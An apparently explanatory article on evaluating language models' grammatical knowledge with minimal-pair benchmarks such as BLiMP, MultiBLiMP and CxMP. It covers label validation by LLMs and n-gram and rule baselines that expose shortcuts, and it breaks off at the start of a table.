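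Newman and colleagues also examined the most and least probable verbs separately. Across object relative clauses, BERT's EW was over 94% for verbs in the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% for verbs in the bottom 0.001%. These extremes can contain very few verbs from the list, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall trend. Text generators often exclude improbable words, which makes a model's output look more systematic than its full set of probabilities. In one of these tests, sampling only from the top 60% of BERT's probability raised the share of correct verbs from 91% to 97%.

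EW is more relevant to whether a model has a general rule of agreement, which should apply to rare verbs as well as common ones. MW is better for predicting how often a reader would see an error. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. In the sentence "The senators that the skater … are young", BERT gave "meets", "encounters" and "sees" each a higher probability than its plural form, so the model's EW for these three verbs is 100%. But the correct forms had a total probability of 0.314 and the incorrect ones 0.090, so sampling from the six forms in proportion to their probabilities would produce a wrong one about 22% of the time.

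## What do broad benchmarks show, and can their labels and averages be trusted?

Broad benchmarks show that language models handle agreement much more reliably than islands, quantifiers or polarity items, a difference that an overall score hides. Most of the benchmarks' labels are right, but native speakers rejected about one in twenty of those they checked in the best-known English benchmark. Researchers who use language models to find bad labels also tend to throw out correctly labeled sentence pairs that are hard for models.

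### How BLiMP works

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is the standard broad test for English. Earlier studies each covered a few constructions with their own sentences and scoring, so their results were hard to combine. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for BLiMP's 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 minimal pairs that test the same contrast. They grouped the paradigms into 12 phenomena that syntax textbooks commonly discuss.

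A program fills the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, compared with under 200 in Marvin and Linzen's test. Each item is labeled for properties such as number, whether a noun is animate, and whether a verb takes an object. To make the pair "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "\*The truck has ever tipped over", the program picks a verb, adds whatever else that verb needs, and changes only the adverb between the two sentences. Some sentences are still odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddness affects both sentences in a pair equally.

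The table gives an example of each phenomenon and the first results, in percent. Warstadt and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

| Phenomenon (paradigms) | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement (2) | Many girls insulted themselves/\*herself. | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner–noun agreement (8) | Rachelle had bought that chair/\*chairs. | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
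| Subject–verb agreement (6) | These casseroles disgust/\*disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Ellipsis (2) | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / \*… one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Irregular forms (2) | Aaron broke/\*broken the unicycle. | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler-gap (7) | Brett knew what/\*that many waiters find. | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
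| Control and raising (5) | There was bound/\*unable to be a fish escaping. | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding (7) | Carlos said that Lori helped him/\*himself. | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Polarity items (7) | The truck has clearly/\*ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure (9) | Rose wasn't disturbing/\*boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers (4) | No boy knew fewer than/\*at most six guys. | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
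| Islands (8) | Which bikes is John fixing? / \*Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| **All 67** | | **61.2** | **69.8** | **81.5** | **88.6** |

Gulordava and colleagues had trained the LSTM on 83 million words of Wikipedia. GPT-2 was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, which Warstadt and colleagues thought was the main reason for its lead. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, but its scores ranged over 29 points, from nearly perfect on the agreement of reflexives to 70.6% on islands, where the LSTM did slightly worse than chance.

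The total also depends on how many paradigms the researchers wrote for each phenomenon. BLiMP has eight paradigms for islands and two for anaphor agreement, so islands count four times as much. There is no agreed list of the core rules of English that would settle the right weights.

To check the labels, 20 people on a crowdsourcing site chose the better sentence in each of five pairs per paradigm, for 6,700 judgments in all. The majority agreed with the label in 96.4% of the pairs. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time, the figure in the "People" column. A model that scores 90% therefore matches the labels more often than a typical individual, but less often than the majority of the 20 people.

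### Where recent models stand

BLiMP totals have barely risen since 2019. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) scored seven open models on the original pairs with the same whole-sentence method, and the totals ranged from 78.4% for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 81.9% for Mistral 7B. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report 83.4% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 84.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

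A difference of a few percentage points between studies means little. Warstadt and colleagues themselves report 81.5% for GPT-2 in their main results and about 84% when they compare its four sizes. The strongest commercial models are missing from these comparisons because the method needs sentence probabilities, which OpenAI, for example, does not provide for GPT-5.

The scoring method has a large effect on accuracy, so the flat totals don't mean that models' grammar has stopped improving. White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP with new words. On the version with common words, a Gemma 4 model trained to follow instructions scored 59.1% when they compared sentence probabilities, and 89.0% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared how strongly it favoured "yes".

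The ranking of grammatical phenomena by accuracy has changed little. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found median scores above 85% for every kind of agreement. The medians for binding, argument structure, polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands were below 75%.

Even the score for a single phenomenon is an average over several paradigms, and their scores can differ enormously. The next table gives the average accuracy of White and Arase's seven models, before any training to follow instructions, on their common-word pairs. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2019 scores because the new pairs were harder for six of the seven models, mostly in a few filler-gap, island and raising paradigms.

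| Phenomenon | Average | Best paradigm | Worst paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 92.5% | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Irregular forms | 88.6% | 91.8% | 85.4% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 83.4% | 92.1% | 66.3% |
| Ellipsis | 81.0% | 99.2% | 62.8% |
| Binding | 78.2% | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Polarity items | 75.6% | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Quantifiers | 74.9% | 98.5% | 35.9% |
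| Control and raising | 74.3% | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Argument structure | 73.1% | 84.1% | 63.4% |
| Filler-gap | 72.9% | 96.0% | 13.5% |
| Islands | 62.8% | 81.4% | 41.2% |

Models do worst on the subject–verb paradigm with an attractor in a relative clause, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". Scoring whole sentences may partly explain this, because "Cheryl bakes" is a likely sequence on its own.

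In filler-gap tests that contrast "what" and "that", the seven models usually preferred "that", even when it was wrong. One paradigm contains pairs like "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "\*Brett knew that many waiters find", where the missing object requires "what". The models got only 24.7% of these right, and 13.5% when more words separated the filler and the gap. When the object was present, so that "that" was correct, they got 96.0% right in the shorter version and 95.5% in the longer one.

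A model that simply preferred "that" to "what" in every sentence would score 100% on one kind of pair and 0% on the other, which is close to the observed pattern. Warstadt and colleagues saw the same imbalance in 2019 and warned against treating a good score on one paradigm as proof of a general rule. For islands, they recommended a factorial design like Wilcox and colleagues', which cancels out such preferences. BLiMP's pairs lack that control, so the poor scores here do not show that the models fail to connect fillers with gaps. Nor do the high scores show that they succeed. (Some BLiMP paradigms also have solutions that need little or no grammar, and small models stay below chance on several others.)

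### The same rules with rarer words

BLiMP mostly uses common words. White and Arase regenerated all 67 of its paradigms in three versions, with nouns, verbs and adjectives of different frequencies. In the version with the rarest words, these occur about once in every 6 to 63 million words of English.

Average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with the rarest, although the sentences became far less probable. This small drop averages over large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on one passive paradigm but rose from 66.3% to 74.7% on sentences with an attractor in a relative clause.

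The passive pairs depend on knowledge of individual verbs. To prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to "\*These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model must have learned that "lug" takes an object and "loll" doesn't. The attractor sentences don't require this knowledge, and rare words make the wrong verb less distracting. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has…", the wrong verb "have" would form the familiar sequence "sergeants have". Replacing "sergeants" with "zombis" makes the sequence much less familiar.

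White and Arase also gave 720 pairs to three native speakers to check whether rare words had made the test invalid. In eight paradigms where the models got worse, people who made a choice were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of "can't decide" answers rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because people didn't know the words. When White and Arase scored the models by asking them, keeping only the pairs that at least two of the three people got right reduced the models' decline from 6.7 to 4.2 points. So part of the decline came from pairs that people couldn't judge either.

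### Other languages

Researchers have built similar benchmarks for many languages, using different methods. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which adds one for Romanian, describes several of them. The Japanese benchmark takes its pairs from linguistics articles, the Irish one uses handwritten pairs, and the Dutch one combines 10 handwritten pairs per paradigm with 90 partly generated ones that people checked.

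#### MultiBLiMP

Writing pairs by hand for a hundred languages would be impractical. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the process and produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. Their program uses two resources that linguists have built up over many years: Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks, and UniMorph, a set of tables that list the forms of words. It works in four steps:

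1. It searches the treebanks for a subject noun and its verb or participle.
2. It checks whether the two really have to agree in that language.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender, turning "The boys walk" into "\*The boys walks".
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each kind, chosen to balance the words, the distance between subject and verb, and the presence of attractors.

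The second step keeps grammatical sentences from being labelled as errors. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a plural or singular verb, so changing a plural verb to singular doesn't make an error. In the treebanks, when a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. Jumelet and colleagues discard a pattern if the evidence shows that the two words match in fewer than 90% of cases.

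They keep it if the evidence is inconclusive, which is common when a treebank is small. For 14 of the 101 languages, no agreement pattern passed the statistical test. Apart from this test, researchers made only spot checks, so the labels are least certain in the languages with the least data.

Automation also limits MultiBLiMP to testing agreement, because the program can introduce an error into a sentence only by changing the form of a word. The benchmark over-represents Indo-European languages, both because they have more treebanks and because this kind of agreement is common in them.

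The best of the 42 models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, each averaged 90.2% accuracy. Both got about 98% right in the 10% of languages most common on the web. In the least common 60% of languages, Llama got 81.1% right and Gemma got 78.3%.

Some of the errors in those languages could reflect bad labels, but much smaller models did better on some of the same pairs. Each Goldfish model learned a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. On the 70 languages they cover, the Goldfish models averaged 93.8%, compared with 92.6% for Llama 3 70B and 93.2% for Gemma 3 27B. In 14 languages, a Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that large models can do worse on a language that makes up a tiny part of their training text, and that regional models may serve speakers of such languages better.

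Models were also more likely to choose the wrong verb if the right one was split into more tokens. Training models to chat lowered their accuracy by about 3 points on average.

High scores on agreement don't guarantee equally high scores on other rules. *BLiMPPI* reports that six models averaged 96.3% on MultiBLiMP's Dutch agreement pairs but 87.9% on 1,771 Dutch pairs with polarity items.

#### Three forms instead of two in Georgian

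Some grammatical rules can be broken in more than one way. In Georgian, a noun's ending marks its role in the sentence, and the right ending depends on the verb. The word for "child" is "bavshvi" (nominative) in "The child draws a picture" but "bavshvma" (ergative) in "The child drew a picture". With verbs meaning roughly "has drawn", the subject takes a third case, the dative.

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, Gallagher and Heyer (2026) made 370 tests from a Georgian treebank, with help from a native speaker for some of the ergative forms. Each test includes all three forms of a noun, and a model passes only if it gives the correct form the highest probability. Random guessing would pass a third of the time.

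Five models that read the words on both sides of the noun chose the correct case in 88.6% of nominative tests, 48.8% of dative tests and 24.4% of ergative tests. They mostly defaulted to the nominative, choosing it in 74.4% of the ergative tests they got wrong. Since the nominative is correct in 220 of the 370 tests, a model that always chose it, whatever the verb, would score 59%.

Gallagher and Heyer link the results to how often each case appears in the treebank, which has 11,438 nominative nouns, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives. The rarity of ergatives is consistent with the models' low score on them, but frequency can't fully explain the results, because the models got about half of the datives wrong even though datives are almost as common as nominatives. Separating the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the rule itself would require comparing two languages.

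Language models can get the ergative right. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of mGPT tuned on Georgian was correct in 84% of tests when scored by whole-sentence probability, compared with 14 to 26% for the other six models.

### From the form of a construction to its meaning

A model could pass every test described so far without understanding any of the sentences. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what a grammatical pattern contributes to meaning. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that Emma is harder to help than Lisa. The test adds one of two continuations, "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" or the same sentence with the names swapped. Both are grammatical, so a model has to use the meaning of "let alone" to prefer the first.

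CxMP contains about 43,000 pairs covering nine constructions. One of these constructions appears in "kicked at the ball", which, unlike "kicked the ball", leaves it unclear whether the foot made contact. At least two of three native speakers agreed with the label on 96.65% of the 896 items checked.

Models did much worse on this than on BLiMP. A medium-sized GPT-2 scored 53.7%, barely better than chance, and even Llama 3.1 70B did poorly on some constructions. GPT-5 interpreted most of them correctly, but its result isn't directly comparable, because Oba and Sugawara had to estimate its preferences from its answers to prompts. A version of GPT-5 had also written the test sentences, which may have made them easier for it.

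The two abilities developed at different times during the training of OLMo 2, an open model. Copies saved during training show that its BLiMP score reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens and then rose by only a point or two, while its CxMP score kept rising until the end.

The model relied on crude rules. For example, after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model may favour "Gianna" both as the person who gave the receipt and as the one who received it. Asking about both roles and swapping the names exposes this.

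Llama 3.1 70B's scores also dropped sharply when invented words replaced the content words, though the scores stayed slightly above chance. The model seems to get much of the meaning from the particular words and only a little from the pattern. Oba and Sugawara cite earlier experiments in which people could work out much of the meaning of such patterns from invented words, but they did not run their own pseudoword test on people.

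### Can language models check the labels?

Warstadt and colleagues checked a small sample of each paradigm, five of its 1,000 pairs. They kept a paradigm if the majority of people agreed with at least four of the five labels, and rejected only two paradigms. A paradigm with a fifth of its labels wrong would still have about a 74% chance of passing.

Later users have found some faults in BLiMP. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) left out six pairs whose two sentences are identical, too few to affect any score. *Under the Influence* (2026) replaced BLiMP's polarity-item pairs with some from BLiMPPI because of problems with the data.

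Having people check every pair would be slow and expensive, so it is tempting to use language models instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this substitution on the two benchmarks they found that publish each person's choices. BLiMP provided 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a Quebec French benchmark, provided 1,693 usable pairs, each judged by 12 people.

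Tang and Qu call a label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. 19 of the BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French pairs (6.6%) have unsupported labels. An unsupported label isn't necessarily wrong, since dialects differ and some contrasts are a matter of degree. For example, only half of the judges preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from".

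Three models then chose the better sentence in each pair, as the people had. The table shows how often each checker's choice on the BLiMP pairs matched the majority choice of a separate group of judges, and how many of the unsupported labels it detected.

| Checker | Matches the majority | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% |
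| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| The three models, by majority | 94.9% | 11% |

The models appear to judge labels very well in the first column and poorly in the second. This can happen because most labels are right. A checker that approved every label without reading the sentences would match the majority in about 94.5% of pairs but catch none of the unsupported labels.

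A single person is also far from ideal, because only about one in six of the pairs they object to turns out to be unsupported. The percentages in the last column are rough because the sample has only 19 unsupported labels.

Tang and Qu also had the models rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and flagged a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. This caught 38 to 52% of the unsupported labels in BLiMP. But across the two benchmarks, it also flagged 5 to 23% of the pairs whose labels at least three-quarters of the people had supported.

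#### The pairs that models reject

Wrongly discarding good pairs matters more when the mistakes aren't random. Tang and Qu tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs that people supported. They had chosen Gemini's ratings as the main filter in advance. The models scored an average of 18.9 points lower on the supported pairs that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Every model scored lower on the flagged pairs under each of the seven filters Tang and Qu tried, including the majority vote.

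The 18.9-point gap comes mostly from French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs. The gap was 19.1 points in French and 15.7 in English. The English figure is based on 23 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29. Some of the French pairs test word choice more than sentence structure. In one such pair, 11 of the 12 judges preferred "Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!" to the same sentence with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven filters flagged this pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence.

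Tang and Qu checked whether any pair that someone objects to is hard for models by using people's objections as the filter. Supported pairs that one person had flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and those flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder, so much of the effect is general difficulty. But the pairs that models flagged by choosing between two sentences were harder still, by about 27 to 32 points. A possible explanation is that the checkers and the models under test had learned similar preferences from similar text, although Tang and Qu did not test this directly.

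#### Higher scores, same ranking

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, so if a filter removes a share $f$ of the pairs, and a model's accuracy is $a_r$ on the removed pairs and $a_k$ on the kept ones, the model's score rises by

$f \times (a_k - a_r)$

In the French benchmark, the main filter removed 426 of the 1,693 pairs, or about 25%. Tang and Qu's figures imply that the ten models averaged 64% on the removed pairs and 88% on the rest, so filtering raised their average accuracy by about 5.9 points. For the two languages combined, the gain was 5.6 points. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change the average.

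Using people's judgments to remove pairs with unsupported labels also raises scores, because models' choices often contradict those labels. The table compares the two by the ten models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | No filter | Human filter | Gemini filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Quebec French | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

In French, the models' average score was 3.4 points higher with the Gemini filter than with the human filter. In English, where the Gemini filter removed only 31 pairs, the averages were the same.

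Rankings barely changed because the models tend to fail on the same sentence pairs, so removing those pairs raises nearly all their scores by a similar amount. Nine of the ten models gained between 5.7 and 7.0 points on the French benchmark. The tenth gained only 2, but it was already last. Across all the filters, at most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. The filtered benchmark is therefore safe to use for ranking models, but it makes them look closer to native speakers than they are.

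Tang and Qu then repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, after setting the prompts, the filter and the criteria for success in advance. Models scored 13.4 points lower on pairs that people supported but Gemini flagged, and removing every pair Gemini flagged raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The comparison between Gemini and people was less clear. Models scored 8.5 points lower on pairs that a single rater objected to, but the difference between this and the 13.4-point drop was within the margin of error. The human and Gemini filters also produced almost the same average score.

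Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. In the French benchmark, people had supported the label in 341 of the 426 pairs that the main filter would have removed.

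## Can a model pass without grammar?

A model can pass many targeted tests without learning the grammatical rule, because some simpler property often separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. In an agreement test, for example, the subject may always be the first noun, so a model can pass by matching the verb to the first noun. Researchers find such shortcuts by studying the test sentences and giving the test to a model too simple to represent syntax, such as an n-gram model. If the simple model passes, the same result from a neural network is only weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

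### The first noun in BLiMP

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) looked for shortcuts in BLiMP. Six of BLiMP's 67 paradigms cover subject–verb agreement. In four of the six, the subject stands right next to the verb, as in "Most glasses scare Martin", so a model has to look back only one word. The other two put a noun in between, as in "Some patients who dislike Kendra negotiate". Matching the verb to the nearest noun would give the wrong answer, because "Kendra" is singular. But the subject is the first noun in the sentence, so a model that matched the last verb to the first noun could pass all six paradigms.

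The pairs for reflexive agreement are easier. In "Sherry can't forget herself", only one noun comes before the reflexive, so no other noun could cause an error. The model only needs to have learned that Sherry is usually a woman's name, which is a fact about a word rather than a rule of syntax.

Templates make such regularities likely because all 1,000 pairs in a paradigm have much the same structure. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues found that a model with a memory of one word could pick out the grammatical questions in pairs built from templates.

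### Baselines without syntax

To see how far a model can get without syntax, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of conversations with young children. One model used the words themselves, and the other used only part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". The researchers included tags because they reasoned that children learn these categories very early. They compared both models with BabyBERTa on BLiMP and on Zorro, a similar test with 23 paradigms and a vocabulary that suits BabyBERTa. BabyBERTa is a small transformer that other researchers had trained on the same transcripts (about five million words).

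A separate study used simple handwritten rules, one per paradigm, that did not refer to sentence structure. The table gives average accuracy and the number of paradigms on which each baseline did at least as well as BabyBERTa.

| | BabyBERTa | Word 5-gram | Tag 5-gram | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, average | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| Zorro, paradigms won | – | 8 of 23 | 8 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
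| BLiMP, average | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 84.4% |
| BLiMP, paradigms won | – | 18 of 67 | 10 of 67 | 61 of 67 |

At least one of the 5-gram models won on 11 of the 23 Zorro paradigms and 23 of the 67 BLiMP paradigms. (The paper's text gives 21 for BLiMP, but its summary table gives 23. The appendix lists scores for 65 of the paradigms, and a 5-gram model wins 22 of those, so 21 is too low.)

#### What the 5-grams show

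These counts make the tests look easier than they are. BabyBERTa scored below 50% in half of the 22 BLiMP wins listed in the appendix, so it was not hard to beat there. A 5-gram model scored above 90% on only six of the 65 paradigms. Two of those six test irregular verb forms, so passing them is little evidence of syntactic knowledge. On pairs such as "Aaron broke/\*broken the unicycle", the word 5-gram scored 99.4% and BabyBERTa 59.8%.

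Neither 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on any of the six agreement paradigms. Even on the four where the subject was next to the verb, the word 5-gram scored only 33 to 51%, probably because most of the word combinations never appeared in its small training text. BabyBERTa scored 60 to 69% on those four, but only 29% and 36% on the two with a noun between the subject and the verb. It therefore can't have been matching verbs to the first noun, although that shortcut was available.

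Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the two 5-gram models got a pair right, which was 83.4% of the time on Zorro and 68.3% on BLiMP. They took this as another sign that surface patterns often suffice. But the BLiMP figure is below the 75% that two models guessing independently would reach, given that both would be wrong only a quarter of the time.

They consider Zorro the weaker benchmark, but one of their arguments uses the wrong score. They say the word 5-gram scored 78.9% on Zorro, far above the 60.5% that a 5-gram model trained on much more text scored on BLiMP. The word 5-gram actually scored 63.4%, and 78.9% was BabyBERTa's score. Their view still has some support, because the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 48% of Zorro's paradigms, compared with 34% of BLiMP's.

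#### What the handwritten rules show

Some of the handwritten rules have nothing to do with grammar. In Zorro's paradigm for one type of island, the third-to-last word is "the" in every grammatical sentence and in none of the ungrammatical ones. In two of BLiMP's polarity-item paradigms, rejecting any sentence that contains "ever" is enough. The rules were right in every pair for 14 of Zorro's 23 paradigms. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that the tests can't rule out a model using these rules, not that any model does.

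However, the people who wrote the rules had seen the answers and could choose a different rule for each paradigm. A language model has to handle all of BLiMP with one set of probabilities. For example, the rule for one filler-gap paradigm chooses the sentence with a question word like "what", and the rule for another chooses the sentence without one, so no model could follow both. The 84.4% average therefore shows how uniform the sentences are within each paradigm. It doesn't estimate how well a single model without grammar would do on the whole benchmark.

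Their rules for BLiMP's agreement paradigms mostly use spelling or sentence length, such as choosing the sentence in which an odd number of words end in "s". These rules were right in only 50 to 73% of pairs. A first-noun rule, which they did not score, would do better, but it requires knowing which words are nouns and which nouns are plural.

### Sentences from linguistics papers

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend using sentences that linguists wrote to test theories of grammar. Their example is LI-Adger, a set of 519 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, with eight versions of each type. It covers many more constructions than BLiMP, and people have rated every sentence. One pair in the set is "John tried to win" and "\*John tried himself to win".

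They arranged the sentences into 2,391 pairs. People's ratings agreed with the linguists' labels 95.7% of the time, and all the language models did worse. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and nearly as well as a larger transformer trained on 10 million words. They argue that if passing showed that a model learns as children do, that conclusion would apply to the trigram model as much as to BabyBERTa.

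The comparison favoured the trigram model, though. It was trained on 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa model trained on children's conversations. Its best score was also corrected for word frequency, using SLOR, while the transformers' scores were not. The result shows that a model can match BabyBERTa on these sentences with two words of context, but not that it could do so if trained on the same text.

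They also measured consistency. The eight versions of a sentence type have the same structure, so a judge who goes by structure should rate them alike. On a common scale, people's ratings of the eight versions had an average standard deviation of 0.29. The transformers' scores varied more, with averages from 0.45 to 0.55. The trigram model's average was the closest to people's when scored by log probability (0.33) but the furthest when scored by SLOR (0.60). Because the results depend so heavily on the scoring method, they are weak evidence that one model is more human-like than another.

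Hu and colleagues, in their paper on string probability, say this study is among those that risk underestimating models' knowledge of grammar, because its sentence pairs are not matched closely enough in meaning. Loose matching could also hide a transformer's advantage over a trigram model, because differences in meaning and vocabulary would determine both models' results on more of the pairs.

People see almost no difference between the sentences in some pairs. They rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" at 1.23 and the supposedly ungrammatical "Sarah accurately counted the change" at 1.21, on a scale where 0 is average. A model still fails this pair if it scores the second sentence higher.

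Hu and colleagues' objection applies to low scores on loosely matched pairs. High scores on BLiMP or Zorro are still open to question, because a model may be able to use a shortcut to tell the sentences in a pair apart without using grammar, even though they are closely matched.

### Does a pass prove more than a failure?

The baselines are part of a dispute about what language models can show about how children learn. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue that a model's successes are more informative than its failures. They propose experiments that remove something children supposedly need, such as examples of a particular construction or an inborn preference for structural rules. If a model learns the grammar anyway, it didn't need what was removed, and children probably don't either, as long as the model has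 no other advantage over them.

A failure is harder to interpret. Children see and touch the things people talk about, hear intonation, and get replies. A model trained only on text has none of these advantages, so it might fail because it lacks them rather than because of what the researchers removed. In practice, taking advantages away from a model is much easier than giving it everything a child has. Warstadt and Bowman add that even a success shows only that children don't need an inborn preference, not that they lack one.

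The claim that a model has no unfair advantage is also disputed. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs)*, Bowers argues that networks and people are poorly matched in both training environments and learning resources.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that the argument depends on the test. They say that if a model can pass by a method people don't use, its success is inconclusive at best.

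Suppose that 95% of models that have a grammatical rule pass a test for it, and only 5% of models without the rule do. A pass is 19 times as likely from a model with the rule as from one without. Now suppose the test has a shortcut that lets 80% of the models without the rule pass. A pass is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a model with the rule, so it is almost worthless as evidence. But a failure is still four times as likely from a model without the rule (20% compared with 5%). On a test with an easy shortcut, a failure can therefore be stronger evidence than a pass.

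Warstadt and Bowman and their critics mostly address different questions. Warstadt and Bowman start from a model that has learned some grammar and ask what follows about children, while their critics ask how anyone knows that the model has learned it. Both sides can be right, since Warstadt and Bowman's argument depends on a test that excludes shortcuts.

Warstadt and Bowman illustrate how easily a test can let a model use a shortcut. They imagine testing agreement in a deeply nested clause, as in "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". The subject "girl" is right next to "lives", so a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would pass, however deep the clause was.

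### Reporting a baseline with every score

*BLiMPPI* includes an n-gram baseline in its results. The benchmark contains 12,866 sentence pairs with polarity items, such as "She does not drink milk anymore" and "\*She drinks milk anymore", across 33 languages. For each language, the researchers trained a 5-gram model on up to about a gigabyte of text, adjusted for differences in how languages are written. These models averaged 63.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.0% for 12 multilingual language models.

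The 5-gram baseline also divides the pairs into two groups. The language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs it got right and 87.7% on the rest. This gap shrinks as models get larger, from 13.1 points for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 2.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter version. Some pairs may be harder for any model, so the gap alone doesn't show that the language models rely on short word sequences. Accuracy on the second group is more useful, since a model must have learned something beyond the 5-gram's word patterns to do well there. The larger Gemma model scored 96.1% on that group.

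#### The exceptions

The 5-gram models scored between 32.6% and 92.3%. Much of this variation comes from how each language expresses negation and how the researchers made the ungrammatical sentences.

| Language | 5-gram accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 92.3% | Only 13 pairs, with the negation close to the polarity item |
| Finnish | 89.5% | A different way of making the ungrammatical sentence |
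| Lithuanian | 89.1% | The same as in Finnish |
| Turkish | 40.7% | Negation is a suffix inside the verb |
| Persian | 34.1% | Negation is a prefix on the verb |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 32.6% | Unclear; only 43 pairs |

In most languages, the ungrammatical sentence lacks the negation. In Finnish and Lithuanian, the negation stays, but a word like "someone" replaces the polarity item. The resulting word sequences seem almost absent from ordinary text, so even a 5-gram model can reject them.

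In Turkish, "yapmadı" means "didn't do" and "yaptı" means "did". A model that reads whole words treats these as unrelated, so it can't learn a general connection between polarity items and the negative suffix. This explains why the 5-gram model has trouble, but not why it scores below 50%, which is possibly because positive verbs are more common.

Sentence length may also matter. Deleting a negative word makes the ungrammatical sentence shorter, which tends to raise its probability. In the seven languages with both kinds of pair, the n-gram models scored 60.0% when the negative word had been deleted and 71.6% when another word had replaced it. The multilingual models scored 90.8% and 93.1%, a much smaller difference.

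A low 5-gram score doesn't rule out every shortcut. Most of the ungrammatical sentences lack a negative word, so a transformer could pass by checking for one anywhere in the sentence. Ruling out that shortcut requires ungrammatical sentences with a negative word in the wrong place, like those Marvin and Linzen used.

*BLiMPPI* recommends n-gram baselines as standard practice. They take little compute and catch shortcuts that involve only a few neighbouring words. Catching shortcuts that work over longer distances requires sentences designed to make those shortcuts fail.

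### Closing the shortcuts in one paradigm

Take BLiMP's agreement paradigm with a relative clause, and the opening "Some patients who dislike Kendra". The correct continuation is "negotiate". At least three linear rules give this answer:

- **First noun:** match the verb to the first noun in the sentence ("patients").
- **Previous verb:** give the verb the same number as the verb before it ("dislike").
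- **Noun before "who":** match the verb to the noun just before "who" ("patients").

The table shows what each rule predicts for this opening and for four new ones. It also includes the most-recent-noun rule, which already gives the wrong verb for the original opening. The correct verb is always "negotiate".

| Opening | First noun | Previous verb | Noun before "who" | Most recent noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
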